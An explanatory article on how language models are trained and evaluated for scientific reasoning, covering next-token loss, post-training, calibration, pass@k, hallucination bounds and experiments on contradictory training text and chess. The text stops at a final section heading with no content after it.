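# Training data and evaluation for scientific reasoning in language models

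## Language models, their training stages and the kinds of reference example

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems use language models, and people use these systems to solve physics problems, check derivations and analyse data. The accuracy of their answers depends heavily on the text and feedback used in training. Developers and scientists supply much of that feedback as reference examples, which are items that a trusted source has made or approved, such as a solved problem or a measured result. They also use such examples to test the finished system. Plain text, answer keys, experts' marks and measurements can all shape a model, and the question is which of them lead it to give true answers, and how reliably.

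### Tokens and the next-token loss

Language models work on tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and returns probabilities for the next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Questions are answered the same way. After a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability and, once "Charles" has been added, gives "Darwin" a high probability.

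Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted a given text. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, that number is the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a sum over the text; dividing by T gives the average per token.

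A model trained on the three-token text "Ice floats." might give a probability of 0.001 to "Ice" as the first token, 0.05 to "floats" after "Ice", and 0.4 to the full stop. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.91, 3.00 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, 3.61. A training step shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If many steps raise the probability of "floats" to 0.20 and leave the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss falls to 3.14. Training on "Ice sinks" would raise the probability of "sinks" in the same way, because the loss doesn't measure whether the text is true.

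### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and usually by far the largest stage. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to lower the next-token loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and habits of speech together. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2", and can also learn from sentences about professors that a professor is a "he".

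The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for every stage of its Olmo models, so readers can see in detail what the models are trained on. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. They follow it with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which is richer in mathematics and code problems, questions with answers, and examples of step-by-step reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Because of midtraining, a recent base model may already have seen many worked problems.

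Post-training covers all training after the base model. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and pair each with a response the model should imitate. The loss has the same form as before, but the formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that only the response tokens count towards it, while the prompt serves as context. People can write the responses, but often a stronger model does, which is called distillation. For scientific problems, the response usually includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly elicits and formats abilities that the base model already has.

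The number of training examples varies widely between models. SU-01, the model in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), was trained on 338,000 solution traces, repeated four times. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model of the same size, was trained on roughly 26.6 million examples, though these also covered chat, tool use and software engineering.

In reinforcement learning, developers supply prompts and a way of scoring responses, but no text to copy. The model writes attempts, a person, program or second model scores them, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect which response people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. SU-01's training used 25,000 prompts with eight attempts at each. Many developers, including the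 Olmo team, add a step between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other.

A score arrives once per attempt, whereas the next-token loss gives a signal at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an attempt that runs to more than a million tokens and ends in only a pass or fail yields less than one bit of information per million tokens. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Per unit of computation, this is roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides. However, the estimate counts all bits equally, even though much of the information from pretraining concerns wording, while a pass or fail on a checked problem concerns correctness.

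Post-training has traditionally been a small part of training. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that it took between 0.3 and 0.5% of all training computation for the earlier OLMo 2 models. Base training for Olmo 3 took about 47 days and post-training took 9, but the 9 days include repeated trial runs and testing, often on fewer chips. There are now exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, states in its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training used more computation than the pretraining of the base model.

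Post-training can have a large effect even when it is a small share of training. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model they developed from it, scored 96.2%. The two scores come from separate test suites, and the Think model writes a long trace before answering, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training added.

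### Calibration and pass@k

The percentage of correct answers doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy or whether the model could have found the answer with more tries, and both matter in science.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

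A model's confidence can be measured without asking the model to state it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either. According to one proposed explanation, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models that score responses during reinforcement learning often give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

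The other measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a batch of five contains a success 67% of the time. In practice nobody knows p, and putting a rough estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

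$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random k of the n attempts include a correct one. They average this over all problems.

Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied enormously in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. On three problems printed in the paper, the chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and at 0.005, even 100 attempts have only about a 39% chance of producing a correct solution. A high pass@100 is also useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt, such as a set of tests for code. A scientist with 100 conflicting derivations and no way to check them is no better off than with one.

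### Five kinds of reference example

Both measures require a way to tell which answers are correct. For example, a school problem might ask how long a ball takes to land if it falls from rest from a window 20 metres above the ground. A model might divide the distance, 20, by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8, and answer 2.0 seconds. The method is wrong because dividing a distance by an acceleration gives seconds squared, and the number is right only because the window is about 20 metres up.

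A reference answer is the final answer that the question writer considers correct, here 2.0 seconds. A program can compare it with the last line of any number of attempts using very little computation, so it is suitable both for testing and for scoring attempts in reinforcement learning. The comparison does not check the reasoning, so the faulty attempt above gets full credit. It also does not check the question writer's assumptions, in this case that air does not slow the ball.

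A worked solution gives the steps from the question to the answer. For example, a ball that falls from rest with constant acceleration g covers a height h = ½gt² in time t, so from 20 metres it lands after t = √(2h/g) = √(40/9.8) = 2.0 seconds. Worked solutions are used mainly in training, as the responses that a model learns to reproduce in supervised fine-tuning, but they can also guide a marker in testing. If its author was competent and careful, a worked solution shows that one particular method leads to the answer, but it does not settle how good a different method is. A student could instead use conservation of energy to find the landing speed, 19.8 metres per second, and divide it by g, which is just as good but looks quite different on the page. Automatic comparison with a reference solution handles such cases badly. When Chen and colleagues scored programs by their textual overlap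 with a reference solution, programs that did not work often scored higher than programs that did.

An expert mark is a qualified person's judgment of the reasoning in a single attempt. A physicist who reads the faulty response might give it 1 point out of 5 and comment that the units do not work out. Reading the reasoning can catch errors that comparison with the reference answer misses, but each new attempt needs another reading. The mark also includes no check on the physicist, who may overlook an error or be stricter than a colleague. Expert marks can be used directly for testing. In training, they can be used as scores for the model's attempts or as examples from which a second model learns to mark.

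With a rubric, the expert writes down the criteria once and others apply them. A rubric for this problem could give 1 point for stating that air resistance is negligible, 2 for using h = ½gt² or an equivalent relation, 1 for correct units throughout and 1 for the answer of 2.0 seconds. The faulty attempt would earn only the last point. A person or a model judge (a language model that grades) can apply the rubric to thousands of attempts, either to test a model or to provide a reward in training. The rubric records only what its author considers important, so errors it doesn't cover go unpenalized. For example, a response could meet all four criteria, add that a heavier ball would land sooner even in a vacuum, and still get full marks. The rubric also doesn't show whether the grader applied the criteria correctly.

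The last kind, an observed outcome, comes from dropping a ball and timing it. For a steel ball, the measured time would be close to 2.0 seconds. For a table-tennis ball, a standard estimate of air drag gives about 2.9 seconds, so the reference answer would be wrong by almost a third. An observed outcome records what happened, within measurement error, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the right answer. It can be used to test a prediction or to reward one in training, though experiments cost money and some results take years to arrive. It covers only the case that someone observed and, like the reference answer, doesn't check the reasoning, so the faulty attempt passes again with the steel ball. A second drop, from 5 metres, would expose the fault, because the method gives 0.5 seconds and the ball takes 1.0.

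## Why fitting a model to text does not make it track truth

Training text often contains both a true and a false version of the same statement. The next-token loss is lowest when the model divides its probability between them in proportion to how often each appears.

### Matching the frequencies of the text

Suppose that ten documents contain the words "The blood in your veins is". Seven continue with "blue", a common error, and three with "red". If nothing earlier in the documents separates the seven from the three, the model has to use the same probabilities in all ten. Let q be its probability for "blue" and 1 − q its probability for "red". The average loss at that token is

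$$L(q) = -0.7\,\ln q - 0.3\,\ln(1-q)$$

A model that gives the error a probability q of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gives it only 0.05 is much closer to the truth about blood, but its loss is 2.11 nats. The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the only point where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. For any number of alternatives, the loss is a fixed amount that depends on the text, here 0.61 nats, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the text's frequencies. The second model's penalty is 1.50 nats.

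A program that draws tokens according to the first model's probabilities will write "blue" 70% of the time. Many programs take the most probable token instead, so they will write "blue" every time.

Real documents usually give some clue to which answer will follow. If the seven errors come from quiz pages and the three correct sentences from physiology textbooks, a model can bring its loss at this token close to zero by predicting "blue" on quiz pages and "red" in textbooks. The model has learned the correct answer, but a user whose question resembles a quiz page will still get the wrong one. The calculation also describes the best possible fit, and experiments with contradictory text have examined when a real model predicts the correct answer more often than that fit would.

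Uneven frequencies in the training data can cause errors even if every sentence is true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model that ignores the brand and predicts "red" with probability 1000/1001 gives the true colour of Brand B's shoes a probability of only about 0.001. Yet its average loss on the colour is only about 0.008 nats. Learning to tell the brands apart would remove only that small loss, so training favours it only weakly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, the base model Qwen3-4B answered 13% correctly. When the researchers listed several of its most probable answers to each question, the list included the correct one 32% of the time. The model had therefore often learned something about the right answer but ranked a wrong one higher.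 These results are consistent with the frequency explanation but don't rule out others.

### Popular misconceptions in larger models

A larger model usually fits its training text better, so if models reproduce what people write, larger ones should repeat popular errors more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this prediction. It calls a false answer that is likely under the training text an "imitative falsehood". GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 for 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better fit to the text should help with that.

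The researchers compiled 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstitions. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, removed the questions it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Human graders marked an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so they accepted "No comment" as truthful.

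The best combination of model and prompt was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

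The researchers had filtered out questions that GPT-3 got right, so its score of 58% understates how well it would do on misconceptions in general. The filter is less likely to explain why larger models scored lower, because that trend also appeared in other model families. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the trend either. The results are from 2021 and mostly cover models without post-training, which has since made models repeat common misconceptions less often. TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence about pretraining than about current assistants.

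### Errors from error-free text

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not prevent all errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements has, in effect, also solved the judging task, so if judging is hard, the model must make some errors when it writes.

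The proof starts with a set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements (V) and errors (E). The training text contains only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement in E.

In the judging task, half of the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement as valid if its own probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of statements it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The result is

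$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least a. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training text. If the model gives rejected statements as much total probability as the text does, that total is b. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of b must fall on errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E|. Errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, so err_iiv is the average of a and b, and a + b equals 2 err_iiv.

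The last term, δ, corrects for cases where the condition in that argument does not hold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. This gap is a weak form of miscalibration.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judge is wrong on 10% of statements and δ is 0.02, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 17%.

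The bound is nearly exact for a person whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects everything and is wrong on half of the test. With δ at zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text always states a date, its δ is 1 and the bound no longer requires any errors.

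Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 70% of the text but have only 60% of the model's probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would then lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to this factor. This is consistent with the finding that base models are well calibrated on short answers. A base model could avoid errors by being badly calibrated, but reducing the loss tends to improve calibration.

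The proof uses only the probabilities of whole statements, so it applies equally to a program that writes a sentence backwards or all at once. In Kalai and colleagues' analysis, the errors come from fitting the distribution of text, so a new architecture trained for the same fit would also make them. People often blame false answers on models producing one word at a time, since a model can begin a sentence it has no valid way to finish, but Kalai and colleagues reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

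Errors are not inevitable for every system, since a program that answered questions from a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would make none. Post-training can also move a model away from the distribution of its training text, although tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

Judging whether a statement is true is hardest when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong from the number that appear exactly once in its training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species that appear there only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the log. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the text,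 a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of questions that those examples answer exactly once, divided by N, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With sr at 0.20, 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the lower bound falls below 8%, so the rule that an sr of 20% means a 20% error rate applies only to very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also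 describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to sr, so the bound can't be made much higher.

The theorem assumes that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. This is reasonable for birthdays, and perhaps for a sample number or instrument setting that only one paper reports, but not for arithmetic or mechanics, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, also requires a very large number of unseen statements. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version's margin of error grows as the training text gets larger relative to the number of unseen statements.

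Miao and Kearns tested the theory using small models and made-up facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that they deliberately worsened calibration by giving selected training examples extra weight, and that this cut false statements by up to 40%. The δ term would lead us to expect this reduction.

Unseen statements also include discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to statements that existing knowledge makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the plausible statements a model proposes have an average chance γ of being true, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every error. That is one discovery per error at γ = 0.5 and one per nine errors at γ = 0.1.

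In their experiments, the researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects on gene regulation. They counted a proposal as a discovery when it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. In both model families they tested, models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. A model that never goes beyond its text makes fewer errors but proposes nothing new, while the proposals of a model that does go beyond it still have to be checked for truth.

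### The separate problem of planning shortcuts

The errors described so far come from fitting the text well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a case where training fails to fit the text well, even though all the text is correct and each question has one answer.

One task uses a graph with several separate paths leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. During training, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes, so after the first step it can find the next node by looking up the one connection that leads onward, without considering the goal. Only the first step requires it to work out which path ends at the goal. Once the model has learned the lookup, it can learn this harder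 skill only from that single token.

Models trained on 200,000 examples learned the training set perfectly. On new graphs they did no better than choosing a path at random, which is 20% accuracy with five paths. When given a random first node, nearly all the models followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the same models to write the path backwards from the goal greatly improved accuracy, because the backward route involves no choice.

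On the graph task, the model has not learned to pick the right first step at all. This differs from the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error, but a program that checks each step and backtracks could still recover.

Later work suggests that the task is hard to learn but not impossible. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) made it learnable with small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes during training or mixing paths of different lengths, though these fixes stopped working on larger graphs. Frydenlund concluded that the wider claim about planning was unfounded or at least very limited. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary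 next-token models can learn the original task if the loss also covers the description of the graph, as it would in pretraining. But as the graphs grew, these models needed far more examples than diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order and learned to start from the goal. Solving this problem would make a model fit its text better, including the text's errors.

### What scientific text leaves out

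Published derivations can resemble the graph task. A mathematician may find a useful substitution by working backwards from the desired result, then present it as the first line of the proof. A reader sees that it works but not how anyone would think of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument suggests that such first lines are hard to learn from polished text, though their main experiments did not test this.

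Papers leave out most failed attempts. A chemist who tries twelve solvents may report only the one that worked. The paper is accurate, but a model trained on many such papers gets few examples of sensible procedures that fail. Scientists need to know about these failures when choosing what to try next.

Journals also tend to favour positive findings, so effects appear more often in published papers than in the full set of experiments. Suppose 20 laboratories test a compound that has no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one will see an effect. If that laboratory publishes and only one of the other 19 does, the literature contains one paper on each side. A model that matches this text gives the effect a probability of 0.5, although the complete results are 19 to 1 against it. Both papers may be honest and competent, so a filter that removes fraudulent or careless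 papers would not correct the imbalance.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues more broadly that training text records what happened under the actual conditions, so a model has no direct way to learn what would have happened under different ones. This is overstated for science, because controlled experiments show what happens both with and without a treatment, and theories predict results in untested cases. The argument is stronger for one-off events and unpublished experiments.

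Models also have trouble with incomplete evidence. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) tested how well models judged whether scientific hypotheses were feasible when given varying amounts of experimental evidence. Models sometimes did worse with part of the evidence than with none, and they rarely questioned whether the evidence tested the hypothesis at all. This may be because published papers nearly always present a hypothesis together with evidence chosen to bear on it, but the experiments did not examine this explanation.

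Galactica, a model that Meta released in 2022, was an early attempt to improve on ordinary web text by training on a curated collection of scientific knowledge instead. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the largest version, with 120 billion parameters (weights), scored 20.4% on the MATH competition problems. PaLM, a general model from Google with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. On a test of equations in LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers, Galactica scored 68.2% and GPT-3 scored 49.0%.

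Careful selection of training text clearly helped Galactica, but it changed only which statements were frequent, and the loss still rewarded matching them. Galactica also got four out of five MATH problems wrong, while post-training has since raised a much smaller model's score above 90%. These results don't show whether Galactica reproduced the gaps and biases of the scientific literature.

Some automated systems learn from experiments instead of from accounts of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them, and used the results to update each hypothesis's probability. In pretraining, by contrast, a hypothesis becomes more probable when more documents repeat it.

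### Tests of reasoning against priors

A model's prior is the probability it gives each possible answer before using the details of a question. In 2026, several groups tested whether post-trained models could override a strong prior when the details called for a different answer.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. In one illustration, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist and university teacher who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model that links relativity with Einstein may pick him despite the "not".

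The researchers also asked the model about the deciding facts separately, to find out whether it knew them. In another version of the test, they supplied both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
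| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution, because a Gemini model wrote the questions.

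Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in pretraining text, but they could not inspect that text. They tested a simple version of this explanation, that models prefer the more famous scientist, and found that every model instead made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize or an institution.

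Language models made similar errors on a set of 500 everyday questions. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, although the prompts contained everything needed to answer.

A model's prior is less helpful when a premise is invented, because the model has to reason from something it has learned is false. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at tracing the consequences of such premises. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, perhaps because stable mechanisms limit what can follow.

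Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a harder task. The models received everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physics and had to infer its rules, state them precisely and predict new cases. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed instead of an acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

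The passes show that models can sometimes reason from unfamiliar rules, though the exact rates are uncertain with only 45 trials. The errors in Decay World are better evidence about the models' priors. The models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they had reverted to the equations of ordinary physics. When Zhang had the models review their own work, they reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

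## When predicting text does favour the correct answer

When half of the training text answers a question correctly, a model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. Some models give it a higher probability. A model that doesn't may still answer correctly nearly every time, because most questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones.

### Contradictory mathematics

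In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that contradicts itself. The main collection had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with an incorrect one.

In one version, the errors were random. A correct derivation simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and a random slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In another version, the same false rule replaced the true one in every problem of a given type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

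The title refers to the hypothesis behind the design. A model that predicts text well has in effect compressed it. One true rule accounts for all the correct answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour the rule. A false rule applied consistently is about as compact as the true one, so training should not favour the true rule over it.

The usual test of such a preference compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model finds the correct one more probable. This test exaggerates the preference. Suppose that a problem has ten possible wrong answers. A model that merely matches frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce. If f is this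 total and p is the probability of the correct answer, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{p}{p + f}$$

In the example the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, which is the neutral value.

| Errors in the training text | Model size (parameters) | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 86 million | 48.8% |
| Random | 474 million | 54.9% |
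| One consistent false rule | 474 million | 49.9% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit | 474 million | 43.4% |

The 86-million-parameter model favoured correct answers over random errors, with a share 9 points above 50%. The same model scored 87.4% on the pairwise test, about four times as far above 50%. On a second collection of problems, from a different generator, the share was 59.4%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model did not favour correct answers. These false answers were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but among answers of equal length the share was still only 49.3%.

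On the main collection, the correct answer's share was below 50% for smaller models even against random errors, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. This doesn't mean that these models favoured false answers. When Krestnikov trained models of that size on similar problems with no errors, the correct answer still got only 64.1%, because the models spread probability over answers that weren't in their training data.

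The experiment in the last row of the table tests whether an error has to be the same everywhere to survive. Krestnikov added one of ten numbers to one of the products in each problem, and a digit of the problem determined which number. The wrong answers varied, but a model could learn to predict them. The share of the correct answer fell below 50% in every model from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When two or three digits determined the error, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share returned to about 49%. However, the correct answer remained more probable than the specific wrong answer the pattern gave. The low share may mean that these models made less confident arithmetic predictions, but the saved data aren't enough to determine this.

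The frequency of consistent errors strongly affected which answer the model preferred. When the false rule made up 60% of the text, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% of the text, in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong answer. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

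Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions by taking the most probable token at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. A preference for truth may explain only part of this gap. When the wrong half of the text is divided among many answers, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if the model gives it no more probability than its share of the text.

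The revised paper withdraws three claims from the first version: that models resist more complicated false rules more strongly, that consistent errors beat the truth, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression therefore remains a possible explanation without direct support. One exception is also unexplained, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and lost to the correct answer by 55.6% to 44.4%. The work has one author, relies mainly on synthetic mathematics and tests models only up to 3.08 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs matched the mathematics results on one point, as models showed no preference for the original when Krestnikov replaced names consistently, for example "France" with "Japan" throughout.

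### Chess models that beat their sources

Chess makes it easy to measure what happens when scattered errors cancel, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess. Each of three models was trained only on games by players rated up to a limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a record, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

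The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program draws from a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable option. With the temperature near 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not exceed the level of its sources.

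Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in their idealised setting. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 behaves like a player picked at random from the training data, so its expected result is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best one's. At low temperature the program plays the move the players would choose most often, which amounts to a vote.

Suppose every player in some position finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six poor moves at random. Players then choose each poor move 10% of the time, so the program, which picks the most common move, always plays the best one, even though each player usually misses it. But if every player makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the program makes that mistake every time.

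The gains came mostly from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different places. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. They found less variety in the moves, but could measure it only in positions that occurred often. They also stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

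### Inferring how reliable an author is

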